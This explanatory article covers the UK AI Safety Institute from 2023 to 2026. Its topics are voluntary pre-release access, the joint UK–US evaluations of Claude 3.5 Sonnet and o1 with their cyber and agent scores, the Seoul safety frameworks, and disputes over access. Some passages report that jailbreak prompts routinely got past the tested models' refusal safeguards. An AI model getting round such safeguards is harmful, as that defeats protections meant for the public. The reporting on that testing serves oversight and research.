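# The UK AI Safety Institute under the Labour government, June 2024 to February 2025

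## The institute that Labour inherited

The UK AI Safety Institute was a team inside the British government that tested advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their defences against misuse. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry in charge of AI policy, and could examine a model before release only if the company that built it agreed. A Conservative government founded the institute in November 2023. Labour took over in July 2024 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Between those dates, the institute tested two models jointly with its American counterpart before their release and followed up on the promises made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Labour had said that a law would make the institute permanent, but no such law was in place during this period.

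### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its purpose was at first mostly economic. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, recounts that ministers wanted the country to have its own AI capabilities and to adopt safe and reliable models widely. They based the taskforce's way of working on the government's Covid-19 vaccine taskforce.

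In June 2023 Sunak announced that Britain would host the first international summit on AI safety, and his government turned the taskforce towards that subject under a new head, the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. Hogarth had signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. The government also renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier AI" is the usual term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. On 2 November 2023, the second and last day of the summit at Bletchley Park, ministers converted the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth as chair.

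The founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), divided up the old taskforce's work. DSIT's policy officials kept the job of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capability, while the institute took on the safety research. Its stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI by evaluating advanced systems, carrying out basic safety research and passing information between governments, companies and academics. The early evaluations were to cover help that a model might give to criminals or weapon-makers, harm to society (such as biased or manipulative output), and abilities that might let a system escape human control. They were also to test the strength of safeguards, the measures built into a model or its service to make it refuse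 harmful requests.

Companies already tested their own models, but ministers said the government should test them too because nobody outside the companies could verify the results, and because tests touching on national security require sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. Emran Mian, a director general at DSIT, told MPs that firms in a rush to market would be "marking their own homework", a remark the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee quoted in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024).

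### Access by agreement

The institute was a directorate of DSIT, a division of the ministry with no separate legal existence. No Act of Parliament set out its functions. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer in the House of Lords, the minister Viscount Camrose (2024) said that the institute reported directly to the Secretary of State, who would update Parliament in the usual way. The institute would publish findings where appropriate, after weighing commercial secrets and national security.

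The institute was expressly not a regulator. It could not demand a model from a company, fine the company or hold up a release. Its founding document also ruled out declaring any system "safe" and left every release decision to others. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in remarks quoted by Ritchie and colleagues that the institute moved as fast as a technology start-up, which he thought extremely unusual for a government. A minister can set up a body of this kind quickly by announcement, and the next minister can rename, shrink or close it in the same way.

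To test models before their public release, known as pre-deployment evaluation, the institute therefore relied on an understanding reached at Bletchley Park on the day it launched. Ten countries and the European Union took part, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its London laboratory Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. In a UK government press release that afternoon, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak called the result a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models before and after release.

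The text itself is much looser. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what the session had agreed, participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models and accepted that these should take place before and after deployment. But no company committed to giving any particular model to any named body by any date. The statement also gives governments a role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". Read literally, that made the United States primarily responsible for overseeing the evaluation of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, with Britain as a partner.

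The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited an April 2024 Politico report that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access to a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do so. When asked in the Commons which models the institute would test before release, the Secretary of State did not confirm any. The committee qualified its response to the report with "if true", and asked the next government to name the models tested, the models withheld and any company that had refused. It described a refusal as a breach of the reported Bletchley agreement. That is hard to sustain given the wording of the chair's statement. A company could refuse access without breaking any law, and arguably without breaking any commitment it had made. The institute did say publicly in May 2024 that it had tested one frontier model before deployment, which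 it did not name, and that companies were engaging with it.

### The institute in May 2024

The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), which Hogarth wrote just before the Seoul summit, gives the fullest picture of what Labour was about to inherit. Hogarth recalled that when he arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed one AI researcher, a policy adviser named Nitarshan Rajkumar. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal were its research directors, and Jade Leung was its chief technology officer. Its external advisory board included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The Commons committee noted that the institute had recruited from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as from universities, and thought the team impressive.

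The figure of 30 covers only technical researchers. The nearest official figure for the institute's whole staff also includes DSIT's AI policy directorate. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bhatti, 2024), a ministerial answer of 19 February, put the two together at roughly 200 officials.

The £100 million that ministers and commentators often quoted for the institute's budget was the initial investment in the taskforce, not a yearly sum. Ritchie and colleagues judge that it greatly exceeded what the EU or the United States had set aside for their equivalents. In the institute's founding document, the Conservative government pledged to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount until the end of the decade, provided that the institute could show it still needed the money. A successor government was free to revisit that pledge. The institute also had priority access to the AI Research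 Resource, a network of publicly funded supercomputers which the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* valued at £300 million in November 2023.

Much of the institute's early diplomacy focused on the United States, where most of the leading developers were. On 1 April 2024 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding between the British institute and the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The two institutes planned to build a common approach to testing, share information about the capabilities and risks of models, and look into exchanging staff. They also planned at least one joint testing exercise "on a publicly accessible model" (UK government, *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety*, 2024). Later that year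 they went further and jointly tested unreleased models. In May the institute added a partnership with its Canadian counterpart and announced an office in San Francisco to work alongside the Americans and recruit in Silicon Valley.

On 20 May the institute published its first technical results, from a baseline exercise its researchers had run in April on five publicly available models. They tested the models on cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of their safeguards and their ability to act autonomously. In some fields the models supplied knowledge that could be used for harm as well as good, and in others they struggled. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts worded to get round a model's refusals, defeated the safeguards. The exercise was useful as a first effort and gave the institute something to measure later models against. But because the five models were already public, it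 did not test the Bletchley understanding, and the findings came too late to influence the decision to release them.

The same progress report also discussed agents, which are models run in a loop with software tools so that they can take many steps towards a goal. Hogarth expected agents to change the kind of risk, because an agent might carry out parts of a crime itself, whereas a model that provides dangerous information is more like a better search engine. The institute's teams were already writing tasks to track this, and it had made Inspect, its software for building and running evaluations, available to anyone.

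The Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted, opened the next day and left work for the next government. Sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised, among other things, to publish safety frameworks in time for a summit in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a company's plan for identifying and managing severe risks from its models. Governments signed a statement of intent to link their safety institutes in a network. Donelan also announced a grants programme for research on making society more resilient to AI risks. By October 2024 it was offering up to £200,000 a project, according to another ministerial answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2024). Sunak called a general election the same week as the summit.

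### New ministers

Keir Starmer took office on 5 July 2024, putting Labour in power for the first time in 14 years, as GZERO Media noted. Peter Kyle replaced Donelan as Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology and became the minister responsible for the institute. In opposition he had shadowed the same brief and criticised the Bletchley summit, calling Sunak an "inaction man" for declining to bind AI companies by law.

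Kyle kept the institute and promised it more security than it had under its founders. His first big decisions on AI were about funding. The BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported that in early August DSIT dropped £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource. DSIT said the previous government had announced these sums without putting them in the department's budget. Andrew Griffith, Kyle's Conservative shadow, replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. Both statements could be true, because a surplus in one year does not pay for a machine that takes several years to build and run. The Herald reported that the £300 million already committed to the AI Research Resource would continue as planned, so the institute's researchers kept their access to existing machines but lost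 the prospect of a larger network.

Two other reports concerned the institute more directly but rest on weaker evidence. Coulter, writing for Reuters on 29 August 2024, cited one source close to DSIT who said the government was considering scrapping the San Francisco office, where staff would have cost more than $100,000 each. The same source thought that "reining in the AI safety stuff" was an easy way for Labour to look different from the Conservatives. Three sources told Coulter that in July Kyle had dismissed Rajkumar, whom the article describes as a co-founder of the institute, from his post as a senior policy adviser. New ministers often bring in their own advisers. Rajkumar announced his departure himself and did not say that anyone had ended his contract. A government spokesperson responded only with a general statement about a continuing commitment to AI and growth. Some months later,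 in the UK government's *FST letter on AI governance*, a minister told a peer that the government was committed to supporting and growing the institute, which fits poorly with a deliberate retreat.

The department around the institute did change. In November, Kyle told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that one of his first acts had been to make DSIT the "digital centre of government" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). He brought in the Government Digital Service and the Incubator for AI, a unit that builds AI tools for public services, and made economic growth the department's measure of success. The institute, which had been the most prominent part of the previous government's AI policy, now sat in a department with many other responsibilities. Some officials remained. Mian, who had defended the institute's testing to MPs, was still a director general and gave evidence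 alongside Kyle.

In *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a written statement to Parliament of 26 July, Kyle (2024) announced that he had appointed Matt Clifford to write his AI strategy. Clifford, a technology entrepreneur and chair of the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had served the previous government as Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit. He was to recommend by September how Britain could build up its AI industry and spread the technology through the economy and public services. A new AI Opportunities Unit in DSIT would help to put the plan into effect. In the same statement Kyle promised an Act of Parliament that would place the institute on a statutory footing and set out its functions. He gave no date for the legislation but said that ministers would launch a consultation "shortly".

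## Two models tested with the United States before release

The institute kept testing unreleased models while it waited for the promised law. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, two weeks before the general election, and announced that it had given the institute early access to the model. The institute tested it and shared the results with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) under the agreement the two governments had signed in April. Anthropic's announcement did not include any scores from these tests.

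In the earlier test, the Americans only received the results. In August, US AISI signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models before and after release, and in the autumn the two institutes jointly tested two models. One was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released under the same name on 22 October. The other was OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which came out on 5 December.

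### How the tests worked

Each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods and discussed what the results meant. According to their technical report on Sonnet, staff had the model for a "limited period". They began with trial runs on a development set, practice tasks separate from the real ones. They read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might hide the model's abilities, and adjusted the prompts and software. Then they ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results and shared their initial findings with Anthropic before it released the model.

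The trial runs matter because a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its ability. Even after the full run, British staff had to repair a tool that kept timing out, and they gave credit for some correct answers submitted in the wrong format. The public has months to learn how to get the best out of a model, and the institutes accepted that users would probably find techniques their staff had missed.

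Many of the tests ran the model as an agent. The evaluators' software sends the model a prompt containing the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a command for a Linux terminal. The software carries out the action in a sealed-off virtual environment, adds the output to the record and sends the model a new prompt. The loop ends when the model completes the task or reaches a limit, which in the American cyber tests was 100 messages per attempt.

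US AISI built its agents with Inspect, software developed by the British institute. American staff adapted two published benchmarks to run on it: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and MLAgentBench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems. In November 2024 the British institute, the non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute launched Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made tests for Inspect. It began with dozens of tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and agent skills, and outside contributors have since helped expand it to more than a hundred. The collection includes Cybench, so researchers without access to unreleased models can repeat part of the joint evaluations on public ones.

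For many tasks the institutes reported Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of ten attempts. The measure suits tasks where the user can easily check for success. Someone trying to break into a computer knows when an attempt has worked, and nine failed attempts may matter little. Pass@10 gives higher scores than Pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. On Cybench, for instance, o1 scored 45% by Pass@10 and 34.5% by Pass@1.

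### The upgraded Sonnet

The British cyber tests consisted of 47 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent had to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. Fifteen came from a public competition. Experts inside and outside the institute wrote the other 32 privately, partly to keep the answers out of the models' training data. Reviewers graded each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it. A "technical non-expert" was someone like a software engineer who knew little about cybersecurity, and a "cybersecurity apprentice" had one to three years of professional experience. The scale went up to a well-resourced nation state, but only a few challenges were above apprentice level and none were above the level of an individual expert.

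The upgraded Sonnet had a Pass@10 score of 90% on the 29 non-expert tasks, against 82% for the previous Sonnet, a lead of about two tasks. On the 14 apprentice tasks it scored 36% against 29%, a lead of one task, which is very weak evidence of greater skill. Every model failed the three tasks that reviewers had placed above apprentice level. On Cybench the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges, one fewer than o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI had released in September.

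British staff also worked with the model on three challenges it had failed, giving it hints or corrections. One challenge involved three separate weaknesses, and the model consistently found two but could not complete the central step even with extra help. This kind of testing is closer to real misuse, in which a person and a model would work together, but it takes much more staff time than an automated test.

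The upgraded Sonnet succeeded in 66% of attempts at software engineering tasks, against 64% for its predecessor. The margin was larger on general reasoning tasks, such as finding information on the web and interpreting data, where it scored 47% against 35% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of the comparison models. The institute disclosed that in these tests staff had not run some tasks the intended number of times and might have recorded some technical faults as failures by the model.

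Both institutes also found that users could routinely bypass the tested version of the model's safeguards, as earlier research had found with other AI systems.

*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes its findings as preliminary because time and resources were limited. US AISI and UK AISI published this summary on 19 November, four weeks after the model went on sale.

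### OpenAI's o1

The second report followed on 18 December, 13 days after o1's release. Staff used the same method, but they still found faults after the full run, so they went back to the practice tasks, made more repairs and ran everything again. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) compared o1 with several models, including the upgraded Sonnet. The table shows the main scores from both reports, with "best other model" meaning the strongest comparison model in each report.

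| Test | Upgraded Sonnet (November) | Best other model | o1 (December) | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK cyber, non-expert level (Pass@10) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK cyber, apprentice level (Pass@10) | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| Cybench (Pass@10) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK software engineering (Pass@1) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning (Pass@1) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |
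| MLAgentBench (average score) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |

In the British tests, o1 did worse than the upgraded Sonnet on the easier cyber tasks and on software engineering, but it did better in the American cyber tests. It solved three Cybench challenges that no other model did, all in cryptography.

The Cybench scores have wide margins of error because they are based on only 40 tasks. Of these, o1 solved 18, or 45%, and the upgraded Sonnet solved 14, or 35%. The standard error, which estimates how much a score might have changed with a different set of similar tasks, was about 8 percentage points for o1 and 7.6 for Sonnet, so the two margins overlap. The institutes calculated it by counting each task result as 1 or 0, then dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of one less than the number of tasks. For o1, that gives √(0.45 × 0.55) ÷ √39, or about 0.08.

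Comparing the models task by task is somewhat clearer, because all of them were tested on the same 40 challenges. o1 solved every challenge that Sonnet solved, plus four more. If the two models were equally good, and each was equally likely to be the one that solved each of those four, o1 would have solved all four about one time in 16. This is weak evidence that o1 was better.

The apprentice-level result is even less certain. There were only 13 tasks at this level in December, so a single task changes the score by about 8 percentage points. The report's summary gives o1's score as 46%, the same as the upgraded Sonnet's, but the body gives it as 36%. A score of 46% corresponds to six tasks out of 13, but no whole number of tasks corresponds to 36%. The body also gives 36% as o1's score on one category of apprentice task, vulnerability discovery, so the overall figure may be a copying error.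 Sonnet's own score at this level had risen from 36% to 46% in a month, although the model was the same. The institute had changed the number of tasks, and chance or differences in the agent may also have contributed.

A larger problem with the o1 results was that the early version the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, a serious handicap in tests that consist of using tools. Staff wrote workarounds but warned that a better-tuned version might score higher on many of the tests. In a British set of a thousand small tasks with tools that might be faulty, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and o1-preview in 73%. Across all the shorter British tasks, o1 was slightly behind Sonnet on single attempts (55% to 58%) and slightly ahead with ten attempts (84% to 81%). These gaps are within the margin of error, but they are what one would expect from a capable model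 that often has trouble using its tools. The software score also came from this early version, which the public never used, so it does not establish that the released o1 was a worse programmer than Sonnet.

### What the results could support

In both reports the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was safe or fit for release. The warning followed from the British institute's founding rule against declaring any system safe. The institutes also did not set a score at which a developer ought to hold a model back. They measured whether a new model could do more than its rivals on certain dangerous tasks, and in 2024 the new models mostly outperformed their rivals only slightly, if at all.

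The British institute published none of its biology findings for either model and gave no reason. US AISI published its results, which came from multiple-choice questions about laboratory research. With software tools, the upgraded Sonnet slightly outscored human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but it trailed them in three of the other four categories. There may be good grounds for keeping the British results secret, since they could help someone choose a model for a weapons project. But the public could not judge how well the institute used sensitive government knowledge in its biology testing. Ministers had justified government testing partly on the grounds that only governments hold such knowledge.

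The o1 report also had no section on safeguards. OpenAI had supplied a version without the full set of protections planned for the public release, which may explain the omission. The evaluation therefore did not show how well the released model would refuse harmful requests.

The institutes reached both developers before release, when changes were still possible, but neither report records either company changing anything as a result. There is better evidence of such changes in Ticong (2026), *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. According to that account, by September 2025 Anthropic was giving government researchers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and had changed its defences because of the findings.

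The cyber scores soon became out of date. In 2024 no model solved a Cybench challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes, and the best models failed more than half of the puzzles meant for someone with one to three years' experience. The institute kept building harder tests, and by April 2026 it was using simulated attacks with many steps, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. This result can't be compared directly with those of 2024, which came from separate puzzles rather than a whole network.

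### Mythos 5.1 and the limits of voluntary access

The institute could run these tests only because the companies agreed to them. Labour planned to make testing agreements binding, but testing still depended on the companies' consent in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, the group of organisations it had formed around the original Mythos model. About a week later, Lucy Fisher and Madhumita Murgia of the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let the institute test the model first, although comparable American bodies had received it.

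The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says the newspaper described this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, claimed only that it was a first for Anthropic. If Politico was right in April 2024 that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet granted access, neither claim is true of the institute's earliest months. The claim about Anthropic may well be true from June 2024 onwards.

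Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. At the model's launch, it had written that only a set of US organisations could use it, and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. That restriction cannot be the whole explanation because, as Ticong points out, the previous model, Mythos 5, had also been limited to selected US organisations after a government review, and the institute had still tested it. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising the company. A spokesperson said that the institute continued to work closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

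Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. It reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. An American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, which seems inconsistent with the British test of GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had come out on 22 September. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI to Bloomberg.

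The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute had more capacity overall than its American counterpart. According to The Next Web, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that the US government increasingly saw its lead in AI as a security asset, and that Britain could not build a strategy on early access to American models.

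McBride's point shows a limit to what compulsory testing could achieve. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. A British law would also put a company in a difficult position if its own government had asked it to wait. The Bletchley statement of 2023 had already left each government to arrange the evaluation of models developed in its own country, and the White House was acting much as that wording allowed.

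The Trump administration soon withdrew the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story of 12 October carried by The Straits Times. American developers could again give the institute early access without going against the administration's wishes, but they had no obligation to do so.

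## After the Seoul summit: safety frameworks, a network of institutes and research grants

The institute relied on companies' consent to test their models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments took the same voluntary approach to how companies managed risk. Labour inherited the job of holding companies to the promises they made there, along with plans for a network of national institutes and a grants programme.

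### What the companies promised

The 16 original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Their safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents includes the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The first four of its eight commitments describe a procedure. A company assesses a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them and gives examples. It then describes how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if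 a model reaches one. If it cannot reduce the risks enough, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

In the remaining commitments, companies promised to keep improving their methods, to give named people responsibility and resources for the work, and to report publicly on how they were carrying it out.

The text left companies a good deal of freedom. They chose their own thresholds, taking advice where appropriate from the government of the country where they had their headquarters. For most of the leading developers that was the US government, as it had been under the Bletchley statement. Companies could withhold commercially sensitive details from the public if the harm from disclosure outweighed the benefit to society, and they could change their approach if they publicly explained why. They also had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders helped to assess their models and frameworks,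 so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

A closing passage specified that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. This requirement was harder than the others to meet with general assurances, because a company that promised to avoid "unacceptable harm" would also have to describe what it would measure.

### The conference in San Francisco

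On 19 September 2024 the government announced a conference to help companies write their frameworks. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) ran it with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November. The government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* described a day and a half of workshops and discussions between the signatories and researchers.

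About 100 people were to attend, by invitation only, and the organisers asked them for papers in advance. In the call for papers, published in AISI's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, they invited companies to present their drafts for comment. They also listed questions that the Seoul text had left open: whether thresholds should depend only on what a model can do, who should set them, and how to check that a safeguard works. Other topics included the help that companies without a framework needed and the cost of protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it. The organisers planned to publish most of the papers, lightly edited, shortly before the event.

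The day after the announcement, someone sent DSIT a freedom-of-information request about the guest list and the cost. DSIT's *Response* (2024) said that the main audience was company employees putting the commitments into practice, with specialist researchers as a second group. Attendees would pay their own way. The department would consider helping a few researchers who could not otherwise come, but nobody employed by a private company. It had not yet settled the institute's own budget for the event and withheld the names of individual guests as personal data.

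The same person wrote back to complain that the answers were incomplete. DSIT's second *Response* (2024) added that the organisers had chosen researchers with a record of high-quality work on the topics in the call, and preferred those with hands-on experience. It gave a capacity limit of 90 and named more than 40 research organisations and public bodies. These included Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models, along with universities, think tanks, the EU AI Office and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The list also included groups that campaign on a wider range of technology issues, such as Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

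A company is more likely to show an unfinished draft to competitors and critics in a private meeting, where the press will not report its faults. But the privacy also meant that the public could not see which faults the critics had found or whether the company had fixed them.

*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) brings together what companies, governments and researchers had learned about writing a safety framework. It divides the work into identifying and assessing risks, reducing them, and governance, meaning the arrangements inside and outside a company that ensure people follow the framework. The paper is dated 5 February 2025, five days before the Paris summit, which was late for companies writing their first framework but still useful for those revising one.

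### Who met the deadline

METR, which had proposed such policies in 2023, kept a list of them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that 12 companies had published one by March 2025. Ten were original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined later.

That count is from the month after the deadline, and including xAI is generous, because its document was a draft describing thresholds and procedures that "could be used". Anthropic's policy dated from September 2023, eight months before Seoul, so the summit did not lead to its creation.

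Six original signatories were missing from the list. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published no framework. The other two, IBM and Samsung, are borderline cases. METR noted in March that both had published "similar documents", but its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a later version of the list, describes IBM's as a summary of existing practices rather than a framework for severe risks. Samsung's covered AI running on its devices.

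On 7 February, three days before the summit, the British government added more names to the list of signatories. MLex (2025) reported a marked increase in Chinese companies, among them MiniMax. By March the list had 20 signatories. MiniMax and another Chinese newcomer, 01.AI, had not published frameworks either.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group in the United States, applied a stricter test than METR by asking whether each of the 16 companies had publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It found that ten had not, including Meta, Mistral and xAI. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists the group's results as six companies complying fully, four partly and six falling short. These figures are consistent with METR's list if the six that fell short were the companies without a proper framework and the four partial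 cases were among the ten that had one.

The Midas Project (2025) did not give high grades even for full compliance. Its best grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and it found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete. The grades are one campaigning group's opinion, but other reviewers judged the documents' quality similarly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and calculated that a company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would still score only a little over half marks.

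### What was in the frameworks

The usual framework links a dangerous ability to a set of protections. Anthropic's policy in early 2025, for instance, had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company would test for this by comparing what attackers could do with the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had money and up to a year. A model that crossed the threshold would need stronger security and safeguards.

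OpenAI rated risks on a scale from low to critical. It would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing one only if that risk was high or lower.

METR checked each of the 12 policies for nine elements and repeated the exercise in December 2025, in a new edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table shows how many policies contained each element.

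| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 9 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on released models | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 |
| A timetable for evaluations | 9 | 9 |
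| Internal or external oversight | 10 | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |

Thresholds and the readiness to stop were central to the Seoul text, but in March the policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had no capability thresholds, and those of Cohere, Nvidia and xAI had no conditions for halting either development or deployment. Of the ten original signatories with a framework, only six had conditions for halting both. Every policy did have a process for changing it.

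Unlike the others, Cohere's framework concentrated on risks to its business customers, such as insecure code and outputs that led to illegal discrimination. Those are real problems for such a company, but the signatories had promised frameworks "focused on severe risks".

Even where a framework included an element, the wording mattered. Meta tied its thresholds to whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a strict reading, a model that made an attack much easier would stay below the threshold if the attackers could have carried it out with another tool. Meta also limited its security measures to what was "commercially practicable", and Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies did something similar. The Seoul commitments contained no exception for cost or competitors' behaviour, though Google's reasoning is understandable,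 because a developer's own precautions can't protect the public from other companies' models.

### What became of the promises

Progress slowed after Paris. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025. METR's December list still had the same 12 companies. The Seoul deadline thus seems to have had a real effect on companies willing to write a framework and little effect on the others.

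Publishing a framework is also weak evidence that staff follow it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) surveyed companies about this. It classed some frameworks as substantially implemented, based on the companies' own answers, but could not establish how far others had been implemented.

In July 2025 a parliamentarian asked what the government was doing to make signatories keep their commitments. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected them to do so, and that the institute was still talking to all the major developers. She did not mention any penalty for breaking the commitments, and none existed.

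By then some companies were revising their promises. METR's *Published company policies* records four versions of Anthropic's policy up to May 2025 and five more in 2026. Companies were allowed to revise their policies, and ought to as they learn from experience, but the direction of the changes troubled the reviewers quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Seven outside experts, grading companies for the Future of Life Institute, concluded that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts". The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and chose a panel with similar concerns, so its judgement of how much the changes matter is open to dispute,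 though it is much easier to check whether a published policy still contains a pause clause.

Legislators elsewhere turned part of what was agreed in Seoul into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. In Britain, the institute continued to rely on persuasion. In October 2026, AISI was still setting out which technical practices frontier developers most urgently needed and how it would work with them to develop those practices.

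### The network of institutes

The governments themselves promised in Seoul to link their safety institutes. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), written by the Washington think tank CSIS before the network's first meeting, lists ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement but are not listed individually, and the tenth place went to Kenya.

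The members differed widely in role and capacity. Britain and the United States were already testing models. The EU sent its AI Office, which is a regulator as well as a centre of expertise. Australia, France and Kenya had not yet set up an official institute.

According to CSIS, the founding statement had no specific goals and no settled way of working. It said only that members "may" coordinate research, share information, develop good practice and exchange or jointly build tests. The think tank still saw practical benefits. Governments could avoid paying for the same research several times, and agreed definitions would spare a company from proving a model safe in ten different ways. The think tank also said openly that the United States had an interest in leading the writing of common practices, since they would mostly affect American companies.

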